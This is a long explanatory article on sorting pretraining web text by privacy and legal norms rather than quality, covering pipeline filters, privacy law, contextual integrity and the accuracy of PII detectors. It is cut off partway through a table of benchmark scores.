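# Can pretraining pipelines classify text by norms rather than quality?

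## How does sorting text by norms differ from sorting it by quality?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its development, in which it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2007, and pass it through a pretraining pipeline, a sequence of programs that extract the text, delete duplicates, filter what remains and mix it with other sources. Developers mostly design the filters to keep text that should make the model better at its tasks.

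A developer sometimes ought not to use a page even though it is accurate, informative and well written. The page might describe a private person's illness, for example, or its author might have shared it with a closed group. Finding such pages is a different task from finding high-quality ones, although the same kind of software might do both.

### The steps of a pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because it gives document counts for each step. The developers took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, and extracted the text from the HTML. They then filtered the resulting 252.6 billion documents with rules that take little compute. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Other rules removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full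 of symbols, and a language detector kept only English. Together, these filters removed about 85% of the documents.

Deduplication removed three-quarters of the remaining pages. Most were exact copies, and many others differed from a retained page only in a header or footer. The team also cut long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents.

The Olmo team then applied a quality filter, which is a rule or classifier that keeps text developers expect to improve a model's performance. Their filter used a small, fast classifier that scores every document. They trained it with chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum as good examples, and 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as bad ones. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. Combining the topics with 20 quality bands gave 480 bins.

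The last step, mixing, sets how much text to draw from each source and bin. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best, and let text from the higher-quality bins appear more than once. The final mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages.

### What a quality score measures

The score that comes out of such a classifier is a measure of resemblance. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual recipe. A developer picks a small trusted set of documents, trains a classifier to tell them from the general crawl, scores the whole crawl, and keeps the top-scoring fraction. If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score of a document x is

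s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where each p is the probability of meeting that document in the set named. So a document ranks high when it is much likelier in the trusted set than in the crawl. Distance from ordinary web text counts for as much as closeness to the trusted text, and this has an odd result. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally raised scores on a test of school science questions. Yet with two of their trusted sets, the strictest filtering produced models that were worse at predicting the trusted text itself than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

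In a second method, which the FineWeb-Edu dataset made popular, a large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer typically keeps pages that score 3 or more. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers on 100,000 web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia while preserving its information. Average scores rose for all three classifiers, and at a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The training labels were partly at fault. On 100 documents chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model that had supplied the labels.

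In *Dolma*, which describes an earlier open corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) object to the term "quality filter" because such filters select by criteria that are "inherently ideological". They have a point, since somebody decided that Wikipedia and chatbot transcripts are examples of good text. Sorting by quality and sorting by norms therefore both involve value judgments, but they differ in what would show a filter to be wrong. A developer can test a quality filter by training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. If the second model does better, the filter has failed at its own purpose. No such experiment could show that it was acceptable to use a page of somebody's medical records.

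### Normative categories

A normative category is a class of text defined by a rule about whether anyone may or should use it, however useful it is. Four kinds matter here. Personal identifiers (also called personally identifiable information, or PII) point to a particular person, such as a name, a phone number or a home address. Sensitive personal information is a fact of a protected kind, such as one about health, religion or a criminal record, together with enough detail to identify the person; European data protection law has its own list of protected kinds. Contextually restricted text is text that people shared under conditions that training may breach, such as a login, a confidence, a licence or an opt-out. The fourth kind is text on subjects that some developers exclude entirely because the knowledge itself is dangerous.

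The Olmo team cleaned a collection of 156 million academic PDFs, aiming to remove documents that contain government ID numbers or login details, or that link a particular person to details of biography, health, location, employment or education. The central difficulty was that a conference paper and a bank statement may give the same names and employers, but only the paper belongs in a training set. After several rounds with human annotators, the team settled on asking, "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" A mid-sized language model checked the first page of each PDF for personal information, a smaller one classified the document type from the first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the two results. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs. The team's step-by-step account of how it processed web pages, a far larger part of the mix, lists no comparable step.

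A quality classifier needs only the text, because it measures only how closely that text resembles other text. A normative label often depends on other facts, such as whether the person named is a public figure, what the website's terms were, or whether the author has since asked for the page to be removed. When the text gives no clue to these facts, a classifier that sees only the text can only guess.

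### Labels that pipelines already attach

Pretraining pipelines now routinely label web text by properties other than quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built the topic scheme that Olmo 3 uses and a matching scheme of 24 formats, such as tutorial, academic writing or question-and-answer forum. They wrote the definitions by hand and refined them after checking how a large model applied them. Then they trained classifiers of 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reproduce the large model's labels with less compute. The two schemes are nearly independent, so format adds information that topic lacks.

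The same work shows how much a quality score depends on subject matter. Wettig and colleagues measured the proportions of topics and formats in the text that the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps, then sampled text in those proportions without using the filter. This alone recovered up to 84% of the filter's benefit.

Two other schemes use finer labels, all intended to improve model performance. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens using a twelve-category taxonomy that includes topic, format, complexity and quality. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small Alibaba model for phones, describes labels for domain, quality, knowledge density, difficulty and style, which the developers use to choose the data for each stage of training.

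Pipelines do include norms, but often as part of quality. *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents DataEvolve, a system in which language models write, test and improve the instructions for cleaning a corpus. Its initial prompt defines "quality" in pretraining data as being natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe, and explains safe as "Minimal toxicity/PII, preserving legitimate diverse content". Another model then scores samples of the cleaned text from 1 to 10, and the system selects the instructions with the highest average. Instructions that repair broken equations but leave phone numbers in could therefore score higher than instructions that remove phone numbers but leave equations broken. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a compact Hindi model, with a "learned quality filtering" stage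 that rates both educational quality and toxicity.

A pipeline can sort text by norms and by quality separately. Soldaini and colleagues describe "quality filtering" and "content filtering" as separate stages, and place toxic text under content filtering. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, lists the masking of personal identifiers and the quality classifier as distinct steps in a single pass. The separation is most explicit in *propella-1* (2026), in which Idahl, Droste and colleagues trained small models to attach 18 labels to each document, including one for educational value, one for content safety, and one for whether the document contains PII. They point out that a document may score well on educational value while containing personal information, which a single score would conceal. A medical case study that names its patient would be an example.

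Computing power isn't much of an obstacle either. In one run, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours on 3,936 graphics processors. They have not yet tested whether training on text selected by these labels produces a better model, and they checked the labels against another language model's answers, with no human reference. The evidence so far is that pipelines can attach normative labels to billions of documents, but it is harder to establish how often those labels are right.

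### If quality filtering stops paying

A quality filter that discards most of the web will also discard much of its personal data, so treating norms as part of quality looks harmless as long as developers filter for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this accidental protection will last.

The researchers asked which version of a dataset yields the best model if computing power is no constraint. Testing this on all of Common Crawl would take too much computing power, so they drew random samples of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often on the same text many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, a full modern pipeline with deduplication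 and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They judged the models mainly by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, averaged over three collections of cleaned or synthetic text. Testing on such text should, if anything, have favoured the filtered versions.

Filtering helped the smallest model, and for four of the five filters, more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text worked better than all five filtered versions with enough training. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model in most of the tests, presumably because related words still occurred together.

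The larger the sample, the more passes a model needs over it before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. The comparison here is with text put through RefinedWeb, a set of rule-based filters that keeps 13%. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models need fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, on a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would do better at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10^26, about one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

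That projection is uncertain because it extends a trend across a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text. The experiments also left out post-training and newer model designs, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole crawl. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is scarce, which is currently everywhere. Still, the performance case for discarding text seems to weaken as models and computing budgets grow, and developers who follow this trend will let back in a lot of text that their quality filters used to remove.

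The normative case does not weaken in the same way, and may well get stronger. Mohri and colleagues argue that false statements do little harm because true ones outnumber them. In a check on four subjects, documents that supported the right answer to a test question were more than ten times as common as documents that contradicted it. But a true statement about a private person's illness is not outnumbered by statements that contradict it. If large models can extract something useful from scrambled text, they can presumably extract something from a leaked record as well.

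### How to score a filter

A filter for a normative category has to give a yes or no about each text, and there are standard ways to count its mistakes. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score at which the filter acts. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly belong there. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and costs precision. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

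F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the filter flags by mistake. Prevalence is the share of all texts that truly belong to the category. Precision depends on all of these:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Prevalence affects the result of this formula more than most people expect. Suppose a developer runs a hypothetical filter with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate on a million texts.

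| Prevalence | Texts in the category | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,500 | about 95% | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | about 16% | 0.27 |

Both rows use the same filter. At the lower prevalence, texts outside the category so outnumber those in it that even a small false positive rate makes five of every six flagged texts mistakes. Getting back to 95% precision there, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in 20,000 texts outside the category.

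On a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, the filter in the second row would wrongly delete about 48 million documents and miss about 485,000 it should have caught. The loss of training text is trivial, about half of one percent, and quality filters routinely discard far more. The errors are more serious if the 48 million documents come disproportionately from particular groups of writers, or if each of the 485,000 exposes someone.

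Published precision figures can overstate how precise a filter would be on the web. Test collections often contain a much higher proportion of positive examples than the web does, because their makers want enough of them to measure recall. On a collection where half the texts belong to the category, the filter in the table would have a precision above 99%.

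## What makes a text personal, sensitive or restricted?

Someone must decide which texts belong in a category before anyone can count a filter's mistakes. The developer decides this for a quality filter, but much of the definition of a normative category comes from legislatures and from ordinary expectations about who may tell what to whom. The resulting definitions differ more than their shared use of "personal" and "sensitive" suggests.

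### What the law counts as personal and sensitive

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name or an ID number can make someone identifiable, but so can a location or facts about their physical, economic or social identity. A person counts as identifiable if the data's holder or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A page about "the pharmacist who lost last year's village election" can therefore be personal data without containing a name, and more text becomes personal data as identifying people gets easier.

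Article 9 singles out special categories of personal data: data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Information about health counts "independent of its source". The article prohibits processing these data, including collecting and storing them, with ten exceptions. Three matter here: the person has given explicit consent, the person has "manifestly made public" the data, or the processing is necessary for legal claims or for courts acting in their judicial capacity. An exception lifts only the special prohibition, so a developer still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. A separate article restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions. The regulation does not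 cover data about dead people, though member states may make their own rules for such data.

The EU's definition of personal data is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily be personal. In October 2026 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

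Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information defines a comparable, narrower class of personal information, called "special care-required personal information". *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) lists its eleven kinds: race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record, having been the victim of a crime, disability, results of medical tests, medical treatment, criminal proceedings, and juvenile protection proceedings. Such a fact counts only if it concerns an identifiable, living person, and it remains protected even if a newspaper or website has already published it. Anyone acquiring such information generally needs that person's consent, with some exceptions, including one for academic research.

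The European and Japanese lists overlap but differ. Japan's list covers crime victims and inherited social status, such as birth into a Buraku community (a group with a long history of discrimination), while the GDPR's special categories include neither. The GDPR covers sexual orientation, which Japan's list omits; Minamoto and colleagues found such texts so often that they added a label for them. Japan's rules also exclude information that merely suggests a protected fact, such as a record that someone borrowed books on religion. The GDPR covers data "revealing" religious belief, which a long enough borrowing record might well do. A classifier trained to reproduce one list would therefore make systematic errors if a developer used it to comply with the other.

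California's initial definition is equally broad. The California Privacy Protection Agency's fact sheet *What Is “Personal Information”?* includes any data that identify a person or household or that someone could associate with one. But the state's privacy law then excludes a great deal. "Publicly available" information is neither personal nor sensitive, according to a bill analysis from the California Assembly. The digest of the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2023) mentions a further exclusion for truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

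According to the digest of the California Legislature's *CA SB435*, "publicly available" information also includes facts passed on by someone the person told, unless the person had restricted them to a specific audience. The bill, from the 2025–2026 session, proposed to delete this clause.

### Contextual integrity

All three laws start from the content of the information, while Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, starts from how it moves. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that gathering and spreading information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to, such as medicine, friendship or voting. Under her theory, a patient who describes a symptom to a doctor gives up some secrecy but no privacy, because patients are supposed to share that information with doctors.

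Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters:

- the **sender**;
- the **recipient**;
- the **subject**, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the **type of information**, such as a symptom, a grade or a salary;
- the **transmission principle**, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence, with consent, by purchase or under a warrant.

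A norm sets the subject, type of information, sender, recipient and terms that people expect in a given context, and a flow of information breaches the norm when these don't match. Suppose a priest repeats a confession to a third party. The subject and type of information are the same as in the confession, but the sender, recipient and terms have changed.

Nissenbaum treats such a mismatch as the start of an evaluation. She presumes in favour of the established norm, then asks whose interests the new flow serves or harms, how it affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it supports the purposes of the context. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But the same purpose can justify reporting an infectious disease to health officials against the patient's wishes.

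She insists that an analyst specify all five values. She cites two large survey experiments in which respondents judged descriptions of information practices. When a description left out some of the values, respondents interpreted it in different ways. This is a problem for anyone who builds a training set by showing annotators isolated sentences, since the annotators will presumably each fill in the missing values differently.

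Under the theory, making information public also does not make every later flow of it appropriate. Nissenbaum's example is putting court records online, which defenders justify by saying that "public is public". The words stay the same, but comparing the five parameters before and after can still reveal a change in the flow. Training adds the developer as a recipient and, if the model memorises the text, anyone who can query the model. Nissenbaum is also "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need a sixth parameter for use, which would help to distinguish indexing a page for search from training on it.

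*The danger of contextual integrity*, a critical article, calls contextual integrity a dominant, perhaps the dominant, theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that research on language models tends to use the theory without adopting its fundamental tenets. A filter that scored sentences only for sensitivity would be a clear example, because it would consider just one of the theory's five parameters.

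### Why a model cannot easily honour these norms

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that a model can respect privacy only if it reveals a secret in the right contexts and to the right people. This requires knowing where people may share the secret, which words convey it, and who already knows it, and they think each of these is hard to establish from text.

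In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's message would leave two others that reveal the secret, and Bob's question does so without mentioning a divorce. The number of people who know something also doesn't determine whether it is secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for about a year before publishing. Much of that material then became public, but their sources' identities had to stay secret.

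Sometimes the person at risk didn't write the text. In the Enron emails, a collection of one company's internal messages that researchers have long used, Brown and colleagues found an employee sending his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. People can also have expectations about how others will use what they publish on the open web. Researchers once extracted a name, address and phone number from a language model. A software developer had posted these details on the code-sharing site GitHub for people who wanted to get in touch about code.

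Part of this argument is out of date. Brown and colleagues supported their doubts about machines' grasp of context with studies of chatbots that responded badly to mentions of suicide or harassment. Current models interpret text far better, and would have little trouble connecting a question about custody with a divorce. The paper's other point, that the relevant context may be absent from the text, applies however capable the model is. As the paper notes, even a human cannot recover context that is missing.

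Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. The Olmo team asks a similar question about PDFs, whether a type of document is "intended for public dissemination", but this concerns the usual intention behind a kind of document rather than the intention behind a particular one. The rule is simpler than the five parameters, but the page may not record the intention either, and Brown and colleagues concede that separating out such text remains challenging.

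### One sentence in four places

Suppose a crawler finds the sentence "Anna Keller has multiple sclerosis" in four places: Keller's public blog, a file that someone stole from a clinic and posted online, a published court judgment, and a post Keller wrote for the other members of a closed support forum. Keller is an invented person, alive and not a public figure. Suppose also that each law applies to the developer. The table gives a plausible reading of each definition, though a court might disagree with some entries.

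| Source | GDPR | Japan | California | Contextual integrity | Brown and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own blog | Special category; prohibition probably lifted | Special care-required | Neither personal nor sensitive | Depends on the norms of blogging | Usable if meant for any public use |
| Leaked clinic file | Special category; prohibition stands | Special care-required | Sensitive | Breach | Exclude |
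| Court judgment | Special category; prohibition probably stands | Special care-required | Neither personal nor sensitive | Disputed | Unclear |
| Closed support forum | Special category; prohibition stands | Special care-required | Sensitive | Breach | Exclude |

Every definition protects the leaked file at least as much as the other three sources, and the forum is almost as clearly protected. A support group may have hundreds of members, but Keller chose the audience, so she has not "manifestly made public" the diagnosis under the European definition or left it unrestricted under the Californian one. The definitions differ on the blog and the judgment.

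Keller published the fact on her blog herself, which probably satisfies the European exception for information that the data subject has made public. The exception would not apply if her sister had published it, even though the words would be just as public. California might still treat the sister's post as publicly available if Keller had told her without restricting the audience. In Nissenbaum's terms, the blog's readers were always an open-ended group, which favours the developer. But a blogger can edit or delete a post and not a trained model, so the terms of the flow have arguably changed.

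The judgment is harder to classify. The GDPR's exception for courts covers the court that wrote it, but not a developer. Unless another exception applies, such as one for research, the developer seems to be prohibited from processing data that anyone may read. Under California law, the same page would count as publicly available. Under the rule Brown and colleagues propose, the answer depends on whether the court's intention counts or Keller's, since the court meant to publish and Keller may have had no choice.

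The European and Japanese laws in the table define the category by content, so the sentence gets the same label wherever it appears. Separate exceptions determine whether someone may process it. A classifier could in principle learn the label from the words, although it would have to assume that Keller is a real, living person. It could not learn from those words which exceptions apply. In California, the label itself depends on whether the information is publicly available.

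### The limit on classifiers that see only the words

The example leads to a simple bound. Suppose that the same words occur many times in a crawl, and that a developer may use them in a share p of those occurrences. A classifier that sees only the words receives identical input every time. If it keeps them, it errs on the share 1 − p that the developer may not use. If it removes them, it errs on the share p. Choosing at random doesn't help: a classifier that keeps the words with probability q has an expected error of

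q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p,

which always lies between p and 1 − p. So no such classifier can expect to err on a smaller share than min(p, 1 − p).

If the four sources are equally common, the bound depends on the definition. For the Japanese label, every occurrence falls in the category, so p = 0 and the words alone can suffice. The European prohibition covers every source except the blog, so p = 1/4. The best policy is to remove every copy, which wrongly removes a quarter of them. For the Californian definition, p = 1/2, and any policy is wrong half the time. A larger model or more training data would not change these figures, because the input lacks the necessary information.

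For a whole crawl, the unavoidable error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all texts, weighted by how often each occurs. Most long documents occur only once, so for them p is the probability that the developer may use the document, given everything in it. A long document usually contains enough clues to bring p close to 0 or 1, so the unavoidable error matters most for short passages and for tools that judge a name or a sentence in isolation.

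The bound also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a developer need not do. If keeping a forbidden copy is c times as bad as removing a permitted one, removal is the better policy whenever c(1 − p) is greater than p. With p = 0.9, a developer should remove every copy if c is greater than nine, even though nine in ten of the removals would be mistakes.

### How much the surroundings reveal

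However, pipelines rarely process a sentence alone. A clinic file has patient numbers and a letterhead, a court judgment has a case number, and a forum thread has replies. Crawlers also record each page's address. This extra information can never raise the minimum error, and in the Keller example the source alone would reduce it to zero under both the European and the Californian readings.

But a clue helps only if it divides the sources the same way the norm does. Suppose the surrounding text shows only whether the author is writing in the first person. That separates the blog and the forum from the file and the judgment, but the minimum error stays at a quarter for the GDPR and a half for California, because each definition still treats the blog and the forum differently.

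Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, offer some evidence that such clues exist. They define sensitivity as a probability given the context inside and outside a document, and they test the idea on tables. In their first method, a language model predicts what type of data a column holds from its name and five values. If the type could be personal, the model uses the rest of the table to classify the column as sensitive or not. For example, an address column might list private homes or only company offices.

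On 66 real tables with 2,061 columns, the method reached 94% recall, against 63% for commercial tools, and it greatly reduced false positives. The second step can only remove flags, so the higher recall must come from the first step, where the model already sees the column's name. The wider context improves precision. Tables are a favourable case, however, because their headings describe the values. The task was also narrower than applying a norm, since the model only had to judge whether a column could identify a person, not whether anyone had permission to use it.

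Their second method uses context from outside the document. In humanitarian data, the location of a hospital may be harmless to publish in one country but dangerous in another, so the system first retrieves the country's data-sharing rules and gives them to the model along with the table. A web pipeline could do something similar with a site's terms of use or its robots.txt file, which specifies what crawlers may collect.

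Pipelines can also destroy context. Text extraction may remove the login notice or page layout that marked a forum as closed. Deduplication is even riskier. If Keller's sentence appears on identical pages from a permissible source and a leak, the pipeline may keep only the permissible copy and lose the evidence of the leak. A developer who wants to use source information has to preserve it through these early steps or apply the normative filter before them.

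Even a perfect record of the source describes the page only as it was on the day of the crawl. If Keller deletes her blog post a week later, the developer's copy will still have the correct address and text. Brown and colleagues point out that a model trained on such a copy becomes an accidental archive of the deleted post.

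## How accurately can software find names, addresses and passwords?

Some of the text a developer may want to keep out of a model has a recognisable form. An email address contains an @ sign, and a credit card number has a limited range of lengths. Software called a span detector locates such items in a text so that a pipeline can mask them and keep the rest of the page. This ought to be the easiest part of sorting text by norms, because the detector only has to find an identifier and usually doesn't determine whether anyone may use it. Email addresses are mostly easy to detect, but names, home addresses and numbers that appear without any explanation are harder.

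### Patterns

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that a string of characters must match. One for American phone numbers might require three digits, then three more, then four, with optional punctuation between the groups. A program marks every place in the text that matches the pattern.

For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues used patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). In documents with five or fewer matches, the pipeline replaced each match with a placeholder. It deleted documents with six or more, because a page full of contact details probably contains other personal data too. The pipeline replaced matches in 0.02% of the web documents and deleted 0.001% of them.

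Those shares look surprisingly low. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten training corpora with similar patterns. It estimated that C4, a cleaned version of one Common Crawl snapshot, contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers, or about one item for every 13 documents. Even though some pages list thousands, that rate is hard to reconcile with Dolma's figure of one document in 5,000.

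Phone numbers are difficult because so many other things have ten digits. The number 2147483647 is the largest value that a common type of computer variable can hold, and it happens to start with a Dallas area code. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, added several checks to the basic pattern:

- No further digit may follow the match.
- The 20 characters before it must not contain a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "ticket".
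- The 50 characters before it must include enough letters, which rules out long lists of bare numbers.
- The area code and the next three digits must be valid in the North American numbering plan.
- The number must not be a known placeholder, such as 1234567890.

They tested the new detector on the Pile, an older corpus that combines 22 sources. By their hand count, the patterns from Elazar and colleagues had a precision near 0 for phone numbers, and the new detector reached about 0.3. Even with these checks, roughly seven in ten of the new detector's matches were not phone numbers.

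Elazar and colleagues had estimated 65% precision for their own phone pattern on the same corpus. The two teams' estimates of how many phone numbers the Pile contains are even further apart, at 38 million and about 300,000. Sampling may explain part of this, since Subramani and colleagues spread their sample across five kinds of source while Elazar and colleagues checked 100 random matches. The stricter rules may also reject many real numbers, but the audits can't show whether they do because they estimate only precision. Measuring recall would require reading a large sample of documents and finding every phone number in it.

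Developers differ on whether to use patterns that produce many false positives. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, masks email and IP addresses but not phone numbers, because the patterns for phone numbers produce too many false positives. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual corpus of text and images, uses a pattern for passport numbers that matches any string of 6 to 15 capital letters or digits, including the word "WARNING".

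### Name recognition and checksums

People's names follow no fixed pattern, so Presidio, a free tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns with a statistical model trained on labelled text to recognise names. According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), Presidio also validates some numbers with a checksum, a calculation that the digits of a genuine number must satisfy. It uses context words too, so it treats a number near "call me at" as more likely to be a phone number. A separate component then replaces whatever the tool has marked.

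In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) ran Presidio and a set of plain patterns on all of C4 and the Pile. They then hand-checked 200 detections of each type from C4. The table gives the share that were correct.

| Type | Presidio | Plain patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99% | 74.5% |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | 98.5% | 7.5% |
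| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| Name | 52% | – |
| IP address | 26% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US bank account number | 0.5% | – |
| US social security number | 0% | 0% |

Checksums account for some of these differences. An IBAN has two check digits, and only about one random string in 97 passes the check. A credit card number has one, which one in ten passes, and a social security number has none. Genuine examples of all three are rare on the web, so without a strong checksum, matches on book numbers and product codes far outnumber them. Phone numbers have no check digit either, but they are common enough that most matches are real.

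C4 may contain social security numbers even though none of the 200 sampled candidates was genuine. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 1.5%, so as many as 35,000 of the 2.35 million candidates that Presidio marked could be genuine.

Presidio marked 1.4 billion pieces of text in C4 as names. At 52% precision, about 750 million of those would be actual names. A developer who masked them all would remove the names of historical figures such as Napoleon and Marie Curie as well as those of private people.

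For the 2023 audit, Subramani and colleagues also read the 100 documents in C4 with the most matches, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names, eight were American voter records with addresses, and five were logs of bank transactions. Another 43 contained only harmless numbers that the tools had misread. Dolma's six-match rule would delete documents like these, including the harmless ones. But about 98% of the documents with any match had six or fewer, so most of the exposure is in ordinary pages with only a few matches each.

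Image collections have the same problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and found personal information in it. The paper argues that using the set could make developers, and companies that deploy the resulting models, subject to American state privacy laws and data protection laws elsewhere.

### Trained token classifiers

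A third kind of detector is a language model that labels every token. One example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and retrain. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe how they built it in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026). They started with a small model trained to predict the next token, replaced its output layer with one that predicts labels, and changed its attention so that each token's label could depend on the words after it as well as those before. Then they trained it on public and synthetic text in which personal details were marked, using larger models to label the public data that had no labels. The finished model has 1.5 billion parameters and uses 50 million of them for each token.

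The filter marks eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It does not mark diagnoses or religious beliefs. Six of the eight labels include the word "private", which builds a norm into them. For example, an email address counts only if someone uses it for personal communication or it identifies a private person, so the filter should not mark a company's general enquiries address.

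Each category has four labels: one each for the beginning, inside and end of a span, and one for a span of a single token. Ordinary text has its own label, which brings the total to 33. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the correct label for "Ben" is "beginning of name" and the correct label for "Morgan" is "end of name".

The model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Choosing the highest score for each token separately can produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. The filter instead looks for the best sequence as a whole. For labels y₁ to y_T, the total is

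score = start(y₁) + Σ token score(y_t) + Σ transition(y_{t−1}, y_t) + end(y_T),

and the Viterbi algorithm finds the sequence with the highest total among those that follow the rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ben" scores 2.0 as ordinary text and 1.8 as the beginning of a name, while "Morgan" scores 0.5 as ordinary text and 2.5 as the end of a name. All other labels score far lower, and the other terms in the formula are zero. If the filter chose the highest-scoring label for each token separately, it would label "Ben" as ordinary text and "Morgan" as the end of a name, which is impossible because the name would have no beginning. Instead, it compares the total scores of permitted sequences. Two ordinary words total 2.5 and a complete name totals 4.3, so the filter marks "Ben Morgan" as a name.

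The same calculation lets a developer trade precision against recall without retraining. A penalty of 2 for starting a span would lower the name's total to 2.3, so the filter would leave it unmarked. A bonus would make the filter mark more of the doubtful cases. The decoder has six such settings, which also control how readily a span continues or ends.

### How well Privacy Filter does

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, de Bourcy and colleagues report a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.96. They then reviewed items that the filter had marked but the benchmark had not. A reasoning model classified about 10,000 of these as genuine personal data, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. Excluding these items raised F1 to 0.974. The correction is reasonable, but it could only raise the score, since the team did not look for identifiers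 that neither the filter nor the benchmark had marked.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the released version of OpenAI's filter on 32 benchmarks without retraining it. On 2,000 examples from the same family of synthetic data, F1 was 0.855. This is lower than OpenAI's 0.96 partly because OpenAI gave credit for each correct token, while Uppala required the exact start and end of each item. Scored by whole items, OpenAI's own result is 0.926.

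The table shows Uppala's F1 scores on six English or mixed-language datasets. Uppala asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to list the personal data in each text.

| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general, synthetic) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (general, synthetic) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
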